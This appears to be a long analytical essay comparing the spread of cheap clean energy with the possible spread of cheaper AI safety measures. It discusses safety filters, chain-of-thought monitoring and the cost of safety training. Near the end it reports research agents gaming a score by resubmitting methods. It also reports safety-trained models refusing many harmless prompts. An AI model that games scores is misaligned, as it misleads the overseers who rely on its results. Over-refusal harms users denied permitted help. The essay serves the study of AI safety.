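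Annual growth in clean energy supply can overtake growth in demand if clean supply keeps growing by a steady percentage. Suppose that clean energy supplies 10 units, demand rises by 1.5 units a year and clean supply grows by 10% a year. In the first year, clean supply grows by 1 unit, two-thirds of the new demand, and fossil use rises by 0.5 units. In the sixth year, clean supply grows by 1.6 units and fossil use begins to fall. If demand rises by 2 units a year instead, fossil use begins to fall in the ninth year. If clean supply grows by only 1 unit every year, fossil use never falls. Le Quéré's view that further acceleration could make emissions fall within a few years is therefore plausible, but whether they do depends on demand as much as on the price of solar panels.

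CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. They produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. But according to the summary in Desdemona Despair, while 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

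Cheap technology does not explain all of the slowdown in global emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before, but fossil emissions alone still grew by 0.9% a year. Part of the slowdown in the total came from a fall in land-use emissions, mainly from deforestation, that had little to do with the price of solar panels. Land-use emissions averaged 21% less than in the previous decade, according to Carbon Brief.

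### Where self-interest stops

Solar power can be cheaper than building a new coal plant but more expensive than running an existing one. Suppose that electricity from a new coal plant costs $75 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for fuel and upkeep. Solar power at the 2025 benchmark of $39 is cheaper when a country needs a new plant. But it costs more than the $30 needed to keep an existing coal plant running, because the owner has already spent the other $45 and cannot get it back. Emissions in the United States rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, partly because coal generation rebounded, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Owners ran their coal plants more when demand grew, even though solar power was cheap.

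A modest policy could sometimes close this gap. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price of a little over $9 a tonne would make the solar farm cheaper than the old plant. For solar with batteries, at the 2025 average of $57 per megawatt-hour, the carbon price would have to exceed $27. Governments would have needed much larger inducements when solar power was expensive. A government that valued cleaner air at more than $27 per megawatt-hour would need no inducement.

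Crowded grids also move the threshold. If a solar farm can sell only three-quarters of its output, the cost of each unit sold rises from $39 to $52. New lines and storage can restore the lost sales, but a solar developer usually cannot decide where power lines go. Somebody has to plan and pay for the network, even where clean power is in the national interest.

Poor countries also face high interest rates, which make solar power more expensive because buyers pay most of its cost at the start. Expensive credit adds less to the cost of a gas generator, which has a low purchase price and high fuel costs. About 90% of investment in the energy transition goes to advanced economies and China and about 2% to Africa, according to MeteoWeb. Later participation is therefore very uneven, although these shares alone don't show that credit is the obstacle, because rich countries also use more energy.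 Lower panel prices cannot remove the political and currency risks that make lenders charge more.

In steel, cement and aviation, most companies still have no cheap alternative. More than half of the carbon dioxide from cement is released by the limestone when it is heated, so switching to clean electricity cannot eliminate it. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and low-emission jet fuel costs at least twice as much as ordinary jet fuel and made up less than 1% of aviation fuel in 2025. A steelmaker that switches to clean hydrogen spends more to make the same steel. The private benefit that Hale describes is close to zero in these industries, because the company does not profit from any improvement in local air.

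The extra cost can still be small for the final buyer. If a car contains a tonne of steel that normally costs $800, and low-carbon steel costs 30% more, the car becomes $240 more expensive, less than 1% of a $30,000 price. A few carmakers with green customers could create an early market for low-carbon steel, as camera and phone makers unintentionally did for batteries. But most steel goes into buildings and machinery, whose buyers seldom choose it for its emissions. Governments have so far had to rely on mandates and subsidies. For example, the European Union requires suppliers to blend 2% low-emission fuel into jet fuel, rising to 6% in 2030.

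Carbon removal is further from paying for itself. New methods, excluding forests, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's yearly fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. The UN's pathway back to 1.5°C would require countries to remove about 320 billion tonnes over the century. This supports Barrett's view that free-riding remains the main obstacle where almost all the benefit goes to others. Forest clearance is a different problem because the people who clear the land often profit from it. Emissions from land use are set to reach 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia.

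Fossil fuel exporters can use clean power at home and still oppose a global transition. When Saudi Arabia generates electricity from sunlight and exports the oil it would have burned, its own emissions fall, but the buyer burns that oil. World emissions fall only to the extent that the extra exports replace other oil production or dirtier fuels. The same government can therefore be keen to adopt solar power, even if late, and oppose any text that mentions phasing out oil, since both choices help its revenue.

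Finally, governments can keep cheap equipment out. The United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and India put a 40% duty on imported solar modules in 2022 to encourage domestic factories. In Hale's terms, these governments accept a higher cost, *c*, in the hope that a domestic industry will bring a larger private benefit, *b*. India's policy may make sense if the country fears depending on a single supplier.

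### How the predictions have fared

The three accounts agree on some predictions, so a success for one is often a success for the others.

| Prediction | Made by | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries adopt clean technology when it pays them | All three | Held widely for solar power, wind power and batteries |
| Other countries continue after a large emitter leaves | Hale and the domestic account, and simple versions of free-riding | Held for submitting pledges |
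| Pledges become stronger as costs fall | Hale | Failed overall in the latest round |
| Countries do little when most of the benefit goes abroad | Free-riding, and Hale until others lower the cost | Held for carbon removal and largely for heavy industry |
| Strong fossil-fuel owners delay adoption | Domestic conflict | Mixed |

Free-riding theorists can fairly say that nobody has refuted their model, which always allowed countries to take measures that pay for themselves. More measures now do so, but the model gives no reason to expect this increase. Hale's model does, so the spread of solar power to places like Pakistan supports his model more than theirs. Hale also expected the Paris process to turn cheaper technology into stronger pledges, and that prediction has been less successful.

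The evidence for the domestic account is also mixed. The American reversal after the 2024 election and the fight over fossil fuels in Antalya look like conflicts between winners and losers. Texas is harder to explain, because its oil and gas owners are among the most powerful in the world, yet the state generates more wind power than any other. One possible explanation is that wind and solar farms took little business from oil producers, who mostly sell fuel for transport, and paid rent to rural landowners who vote for the same party as the oil producers. If that is right, oil owners in Texas should resist electric vehicles more than they resisted wind turbines.

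## The case that cheaper safety could spread among AI developers

Pakistani households bought solar panels to save money, after other countries' purchases had helped make the panels cheap. Similarly, if early adopters bring down the cost of an AI safety measure, later developers might use it for their own benefit, even if they care little about the risk to others.

Several authors compare AI safety with climate action. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from about spring 2023, notes that solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as when the post appeared. It suggests that better alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems do what people intend) could likewise make AI safety less of a burden. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, take low-emission technology as a model for handling risks from AI and synthetic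 biology. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety to a stable climate because everyone benefits from both and each actor would rather let others provide them. These comparisons are broad, and applying Hale's model to AI term by term is a further inference.

### The price of restraint

A safety measure can add to an AI developer's running costs, such as staff, tests and computing power. It can also reduce a model's capability, for example by making it refuse harmless requests or perform worse. Finally, it can delay a system or, in the extreme case, lead the developer never to build it.

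Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give examples of each in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Developers have to pay for better data, testing and research. A self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but less useful. A company that takes longer may lose the advantage of being first. A company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties loses all the revenue from it.

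The safety tax consists of the cost of running safety measures and the capability lost to them, and better techniques can reduce both while leaving the delay before release unchanged. Suppose a filter that screens requests to a chatbot costs a developer 3 in compute and 2 in customers who leave because it blocks harmless questions. The developer also tests the system for four months before release, which costs 5 in lost sales. A better filter cuts the first two costs by 90%, so the price of restraint falls from 10 to 5.5. A free filter that never blocked harmless questions would save only another 0.5, because the testing delay would still cost 5.

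How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how much it would gain by being first. Askell and colleagues note that a leader can win customers who find it hard to switch later, and can secure scarce talent and hardware. But followers can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. Askell and colleagues do not claim to know how large the advantage of being first is in AI.

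Developers have some choice over whether more safety research reduces service to customers or slows research into stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that uses 50% of its compute for research into stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. At these shares, it needs 18 months to get from a model that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. If it raises the safety share to 15% by taking compute from customers, they get 22% less, but each new model arrives on schedule. If it takes the compute from research instead, under Gan's baseline assumptions, research slows by about 11% and the 18 months become a little over 19.

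Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Customers can give up about two months' worth of services over 18 months. Redirecting those resources to safety research, with more of them used early on, reduces the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements of how dangerous AI is, but the comparison suggests that developers could make substantial progress on safety without delay. A 51% risk is still enormous, though, and Gan finds that slowing research becomes more attractive as the safety budget grows.

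### Hale's terms applied to AI

| In Hale's model | Climate | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Countries, cities, companies | Developers, large customers, governments, universities |
| Past action, A | Panels and turbines already built | Safety research already published, tools already in use |
| Cost of acting, c | Cost of clean technology | Price of restraint |
| Private benefit, b | Cleaner air, energy security, new industries | Reliability, customers' trust, less liability |
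| Value of the public good, v | Less damage from warming | Fewer accidents and less misuse |

Developers can benefit privately from adopting some safety measures. Askell and colleagues explain that customers will pay more for safer products if they can recognise them, while a harmful product damages its maker's reputation and may lead to lawsuits or regulation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best example of safety research spreading among AI developers. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and other developers adopted it without a treaty requiring them to, because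 it made their chatbots more useful.

Askell and colleagues nevertheless think that the private benefits are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. A disaster could also cause more damage than the company could pay for. They argue that regulation, liability and market pressure keep drug companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, by making those companies bear more of the cost of failure. Better safety testing or clearer liability law could raise *b* in AI too, even if the cost of safety measures stayed the same.

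Like countries, developers differ in how much they stand to gain. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals has more to lose from an unreliable model than one that sells a game. Some developers also have staff who care about the risks apart from any commercial benefit. Second Thoughts notes that many people who build AI acknowledge serious safety concerns, whereas for much of the climate movement's history few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem. Willing first movers may therefore be easier to find in AI than they were in climate.

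### How learning could spread

Early safety work can lower costs for later developers. A published paper saves them the research, and free software saves them much of the engineering. Employees who change jobs bring practical knowledge that papers leave out. A common standard lets suppliers and customers prepare for one method instead of several. Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI researchers have traditionally published papers openly and shared software, so advances in safety tend to influence practice across the field even if a company keeps them secret for a time.

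Knowledge of this kind can spread faster than cheap solar power did, because copying software costs almost nothing, while every solar panel has to be manufactured. Under Wright's law, panels became cheaper only as cumulative production repeatedly doubled. If most of the cost of a safety measure lies in inventing it, one discovery could lower the cost for every developer at once. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "single best-shot" model of supplying a public good, and suggest it might apply to formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a specification. A measure that needs a lot of compute every time someone uses the model would become cheaper more gradually.

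A company can share some safety work with a rival without helping it build a more powerful system. Blomquist and colleagues list work that developers can separate from research into stronger models, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. But alignment research and reliability improvements often make a model more capable as well. This gives a developer more reason to adopt them but less reason to share them, so the measures with the largest private benefits may spread more slowly than the others.

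Companies could share the cost of some of this work from the start. Askell and colleagues propose joint research on safety problems, common benchmarks and shared datasets, within the limits of competition law. Governments can also start locally. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to safety improvements in the United States that eventually contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar order. In these fields, safety practices spread from one country to others, although international rules and inspections contributed to this as well as falling costs.

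### When adoption pays

Suppose there are two AI developers. A developer that adopts a safety measure gains a private benefit of 2 and gives the other a benefit of 4, because the measure reduces the chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry.

| | Measure costs 5 | Measure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 1 each | 5 each |
| One adopts | −3 for the adopter, 4 for the other | 1 for the adopter, 4 for the other |
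| Neither adopts | 0 each | 0 each |

When adoption costs 5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off by 3 not adopting, whatever the other does. When it costs 1, a developer gets 1 instead of 0 by adopting alone, and 5 instead of 4 by adopting when its rival does. Each therefore adopts without needing a promise from the other.

Somebody still has to bring the cost down from 5 to 1. Suppose a third developer sells mainly to hospitals and would gain a private benefit of 5.5 from the safety measure. It adopts the measure at a cost of 5 and publishes its tools, which lowers the cost to 1 for the other two. This is catalytic cooperation in Hale's sense. If no such developer exists, a government or a charity could pay for the early work.

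A smaller fall in cost can also help. If the measure costs 2.5, neither developer will adopt it voluntarily, but the inducement cost falls from 3 to 0.5. A small fine or a preference in government contracts might then be enough. Second Thoughts makes a similar argument about politics. Voters would not have accepted requirements to use the clean technology of the 1970s, but governments can now mandate heat pumps and electric cars because these have improved so much. Governments could likewise require companies to watermark AI-generated content if someone invented a watermark that was hard to remove. Second Thoughts adds that mandates may be necessary even for measures that save money, since polluters often neglect insulation and other improvements that would pay for themselves.

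Cheaper safety can also reduce how much developers need to trust one another. Askell and colleagues show that cooperation depends partly on how likely a developer thinks it is that others will cooperate, and partly on how much it loses if they do not. For example, suppose that a developer that adopts the measure alone also has to spend 3 on adapting its customers' software, whereas two adopters could rely on a common standard. Let *p* be the chance that the other developer adopts. At a cost of 1, adopting is better if

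5p − 2(1 − p) > 4p

or if *p* is above two-thirds. At a cost of 0.5, *p* has to be above only one-half. The developers are now in a Stag Hunt, where each wants to adopt if the other is likely enough to do the same.

These examples use one number for everything a developer loses through restraint. If most of that loss comes from delay, a cheaper filter may leave the developers in the left-hand column of the table. It is also unclear how far the costs of real safety techniques have fallen.

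### Computing prices and the safety tax

Compute has become much cheaper over the years, which could make developers safer or more reckless. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race to build a new system and divide their compute between performance and safety. Apart from constants, their two equations are

performance = (compute for performance)^β

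safety = (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

The table shows what happens if both exponents are 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of compute.

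| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.8 times as high |
| 0 | Twice as high |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | 29% lower |

Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical developers compete and choose their own spending. Cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. They checked this by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

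This result means that researchers can help not only by making a safety technique cheaper, but also by looking for techniques that keep working as models become more powerful, which lowers θ. If θ is low enough, developers become safer as compute gets cheaper, without any agreement between them. Jensen and colleagues think that the safety tax may be small or even negative where only safe systems sell, and give self-driving cars as an example. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly as they grew. That is encouraging, but avoiding offensive or dangerous answers in a chatbot may be much easier than controlling a system that outperforms its makers.

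Their results on subsidies differ more from the climate case. Every early buyer of solar panels helped to lower the price, but in this model the effect of cheap compute depends on which developer receives it. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can be careful. But a modest subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often raises the risk, partly because the developer can spend the compute on performance too. A government that wanted to start a catalytic process would therefore do better to pay for safety research and publish the results than to give a favoured company cheap compute.

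### Safer designs as substitutes

The safeguards considered so far are additions to an AI system, much as a filter on a coal plant's chimney removes sulphur. However cheap the filter becomes, a plant with one still costs more to run than the same plant without it, but solar power replaces the coal plant and can cost less. Sandbrink et al., who recommend developing risk-reducing technologies ahead of dangerous ones, draw this distinction between safety technologies and substitutes, and add defensive technologies as another kind. In AI, a defensive technology might be software that detects automated cyberattacks, which protects its users even if the developer of the attacking AI takes no precautions.

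Sandbrink et al.'s approach works only if people can predict which technologies will be dangerous and influence the order in which they arrive. They think both are sometimes possible. An earlier working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), argues that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar power, for example, began to replace coal more than a century after coal plants became common. Nielsen (2024), writing about the same idea, stresses that institutions, and crucially markets, need to favour technologies that improve safety. Markets would already favour a safer substitute if customers preferred it.

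In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a possible substitute for AI agents. Many developers are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. Bengio worries that a capable agent might pursue goals its makers never intended. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer, and people would then decide what to do.

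A substitute of this kind could reduce a part of the price of restraint that safeguards do not, namely the profit a developer loses by not building a dangerous system. Suppose a developer decides that an agent worth 10 in profit is too dangerous to build. If it has nothing else to sell, it loses 10. If it can earn 7 by selling a Scientist AI instead, it loses only 3.

Customers would still have to want the safer product. A factory's machines run equally well on electricity from solar panels or coal plants, but Scientist AI would offer only part of what an agent offers. A drug company that wants hypotheses about a disease might lose little by choosing it, but a software company that wants a system to find and fix faults overnight would lose most of what it is paying for.

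For example, suppose an agent does work worth 100 to a customer and costs 40, for a net gain of 60. A Scientist AI that is worth 70 and costs 20 brings a net gain of 50, so the customer chooses the agent even though the Scientist AI is half the price. If the customer also had to spend 15 on supervising and insuring the agent, the agent's net gain would fall to 45 and the customer would choose the Scientist AI. Customers can therefore prefer the safer design even if it doesn't match the agent in everything, as long as it brings them a larger gain after all costs, including those that come from the agent's risks.

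Second Thoughts lists several reasons why AI safety may be harder than climate change, including doubt that safe AI will ever be economically superior to unsafe AI. That doubt is reasonable for safeguards that only add cost and for substitutes that must compete with agents at everything they do, but it is less convincing for particular uses. Solar panels had a market in remote telephone relays long before they could compete with coal on the grid. Scientific research and medical advice could be similar early markets for Scientist AI, because customers there care a great deal about correct answers and often want a person to make the final decision.

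Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. This would preserve more of the agent's usefulness than replacing it would, but the developer would have to run both systems. How much the developer gave up for safety would again depend on how much compute Scientist AI needed and how many harmless actions it blocked.

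## Whether AI safety techniques are becoming cheaper

Some AI safety techniques have become much cheaper since 2025. The clearest case is Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, which added about 24% to the computing cost of running a model in early 2025 and about 1% a year later. Other drawbacks, such as the reasoning ability that models lose in safety training, vary so much with the model and the test that the measurements don't yet show a trend.

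### The alignment tax before reasoning models

The early measurements are now mostly of historical interest. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that a prompt asking a model to be helpful, honest and harmless slightly reduced its performance, and that the reduction depended little on the model's size. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), published a few months later, reports that the two main stages of training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3 itself.

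*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and others, who found that training from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Researchers reduced these losses, but a slight loss remained.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

The problem reappeared in a larger form in reasoning models, which write out steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chatbot to reason. They trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One set had short, direct refusals, and another had long reasoning followed by a refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

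| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had undone much of the chatbot's earlier safety training, so a developer would have had to repeat the safety training. The safest version also reasoned worse than the chatbot had before the reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the drawback was almost entirely lost capability.

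The long-reasoning examples lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test by only 1 percentage point, but lowered the score of a model called LIMO by 8 points without making it any safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written the examples.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short refusals reduced the average reasoning accuracy of a smaller model, s1.1-7B, from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten ones reduced it only to 48.7%, preventing about three-quarters of the loss. With another set of examples, STAR-1, rewriting prevented only a fifth of the loss. Rewriting the short refusals also made the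 model slightly less safe, with 3.7% unsafe responses instead of 0.5%, compared with 62% before any safety training.

Developers can also leave most of the model unchanged during safety training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained only a small set of added parameters and reported that reasoning ability stayed close to its original level.

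Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the loss. At each step of training, their method calculates which change to the model would most improve safety (gₛ) and which would most improve reasoning (gᵣ). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

new safety change = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / |gᵣ|²] gᵣ

For example, if gᵣ is (1, 0) and gₛ is (−1, 2), the method uses (0, 2). A small step in that direction keeps four-fifths of the safety improvement without harming reasoning, but larger steps can still do some harm.

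In Sun and colleagues' tests, the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44% to 93%, while its score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. But the drawback had partly shifted from weaker reasoning to unnecessary refusals, as the model refused 48% of harmless test prompts, up from 5%. Adding harmless questions to the training reduced this to 22%, with slightly lower safety scores. The test prompts resemble harmful ones, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.

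The choice of model and tests can affect the measured safety tax as much as the method does. Sun and colleagues found that the STAR-1 examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4 points, while Xie and colleagues had earlier found a 17-point loss from the same examples in a different model of that size, using different tests. The drop from 31 points to less than 1 across these results, in under two years, is therefore not enough to show that the safety tax fell by that much.

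### Filters for dangerous requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate, smaller models that check conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with things like chemical weapons. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. The table compares the improved version, described in Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), with its successor, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

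| | Early 2025 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Most of the saving comes from running compute-intensive checks only where a lighter one finds something suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version whose first filter used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. Checking a conversation therefore took, on average, about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as using the second filter on everything. The final version's first check uses even less compute because it reuses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer.

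Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but they measure it from an interim version that used 50% more compute than the original. Increasing the original's 23.7% overhead by half and dividing by 40 gives 0.9%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

Nordhaus's objection applies here too, since some of the fall might have happened without new safety research as small models improved. Anthropic built the later filters on newer versions of its small commercial models, and updating the second filter cut the cost to a third by itself. If we divide the credit logarithmically, as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar panels, the update accounts for about 30% of the 40-fold fall.

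The percentages also depend on which model the filter protects. A filter that costs $1 to run adds 1% to the cost of a model that costs $100 to run, but 5% if the model costs $20. Anthropic's 1% is for Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models, so a developer with a small, cheap model might pay proportionally more. The refusal figures also come from different samples. The earlier one is based on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals, while the later one covers a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 use. Even so, the fall in cost is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

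### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this works much better than checking only the model's actions and answers. It works better still when the model reasons at length. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be almost as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

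OpenAI calls this price the monitorability tax. Suppose a large model costs 4 units per page of reasoning and needs two pages, while a small one costs 1 unit per page and needs twelve. Using the small model costs 12 units instead of 8, so the tax is 50%. OpenAI's real figures vary with the size of the model and the amount of reasoning, so there is no single rate to track over time. The company also uses the term for the slight loss of capability.

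The results come from one training run per model size and cover mathematics, science and coding. One cheaper option is to ask the model follow-up questions about its answer. In OpenAI's tests, this made the model's behaviour easier to monitor, and a developer pays for it only when something needs a closer look.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI measure the readability of a model's reasoning differently. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour. A developer could improve on one measure without improving on the other, so the cost per unit of readability is not comparable between the two companies.

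### Automated alignment research

AI could also lower the cost of finding new safety techniques. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to fix, including deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the method and rejected it if it clearly weakened the model's general abilities. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

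Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also improved scores on tests that the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours allowed. The $4 does not include the processors used for training. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

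In another experiment, agents built from a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The agents used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison favors the agents, because the experiment covered only ten faults and the early version had already had some safety training. The agents were also trying to improve the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

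Automated research still needs checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about unintentional mistakes. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

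Checking also limits how far the cost can fall. Suppose a project takes one person 40 hours, and a colleague needs 10 hours to check it. At $150 an hour, the total is $7,500. If an agent does the 40 hours of work for $160 and the colleague still checks it, the total falls to $1,660. The research is 37 times cheaper, but the checked result is only 4.5 times cheaper. If people need longer to find an agent's mistakes than a colleague's, the saving is smaller still.

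### Free tools and who uses them

Much of this work is free to copy. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. It handles routine jobs such as running a model through a set of tasks, giving it tools and scoring its answers, so developers don't have to write their own software for this. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, switched from its own software to Inspect.

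Anthropic has released the software that runs its automated researchers, and Emmons and colleagues published instructions that let any capable language model apply their measure. OpenAI released most of its test data, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A developer that uses Anthropic's software still has to pay for the agents and processors, and one that copies Anthropic's filters still has to train a new first check for its own model.

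Free material has helped later researchers. Huang and colleagues published their short refusals, and a year later Xie and colleagues used them to develop a method that reduces the loss of reasoning ability. Xie's group trained its models on four workstation processors, which is very little hardware by a large AI company's standards. Some of the researchers who wrote these later papers work for Chinese companies, including Didi and Alibaba, so businesses as well as universities are interested in the work.

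Hale's model would predict this for research, but it is much weaker evidence that poorer developers sell safer products because the tools are free. Stronger evidence would be developers that had released models without much testing and began testing when a free tool appeared, not in response to a new law or a large customer. Download counts would not be enough, because a company may use a free tool to replace tests it was already running.

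### Why this is not yet a learning curve

Wright's law needs a standard unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. Safety research has no agreed equivalent, so the learning rate depends heavily on what we count.

The extra computation needed to run Anthropic's filters fell from 23.7% to 1%. If experience is measured by published versions, it doubled once, from one to two, and the learning rate is 96%. If it is measured by conversations checked, and that number doubled ten times, the learning rate is 27%. Many different curves can pass through two points, so we cannot tell from these data which measure is right, or whether the next doubling will bring any further reduction.

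The filters' overhead also fell largely because engineers redesigned them, not just because Anthropic used them more. One redesign can remove most of a filter's overhead, but later redesigns can't repeat that reduction, since an overhead of 1% can fall by only one more percentage point.

Finally, most of the figures come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic measured its own filters, and academics usually compare their new method with older ones that they had less reason to improve. Buyers and sellers of solar panels also have interests, but they agree on a price that others can check. Independent researchers could produce similarly checkable figures for AI by running the same safety methods on the same models every year and recording the computing power used, the accuracy lost and the number of requests wrongly refused.

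### Fixed and adequate protection

Even a reliable learning curve might measure only what a developer pays to stop a given share of harmful requests. Adequate protection means keeping the remaining harm acceptably low, which can become more expensive as models become able to do more damage.

Suppose each layer of filters stops 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, and each new generation of models makes a successful misuse ten times as harmful. The developer then needs one more layer per generation to keep the expected harm the same. The table shows the total cost when the first layer costs 3 and layers become cheaper with each generation.

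| Generation | Layers needed | Total cost if layers become 50% cheaper each time | Total cost if layers become 20% cheaper each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 3 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 4th | 4 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

In the right-hand column, the cost of each layer falls by about half between the first and fourth generations, but the cost of adequate protection doubles. The example is also optimistic, because similar filters tend to miss the same requests, so a second layer may stop far fewer than 90% of the requests the first one misses. The same question of whether techniques improve faster than the need for them arises with Jensen and colleagues' θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

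Fixing weaknesses that further testing revealed in the original version of Anthropic's filters raised their computing cost by 50%, before the later redesign lowered it. Reasoning training also made protection more expensive, by weakening safeguards that developers had already paid for. OpenAI expects that developers may have to start paying the monitorability tax as they use models for more serious work.

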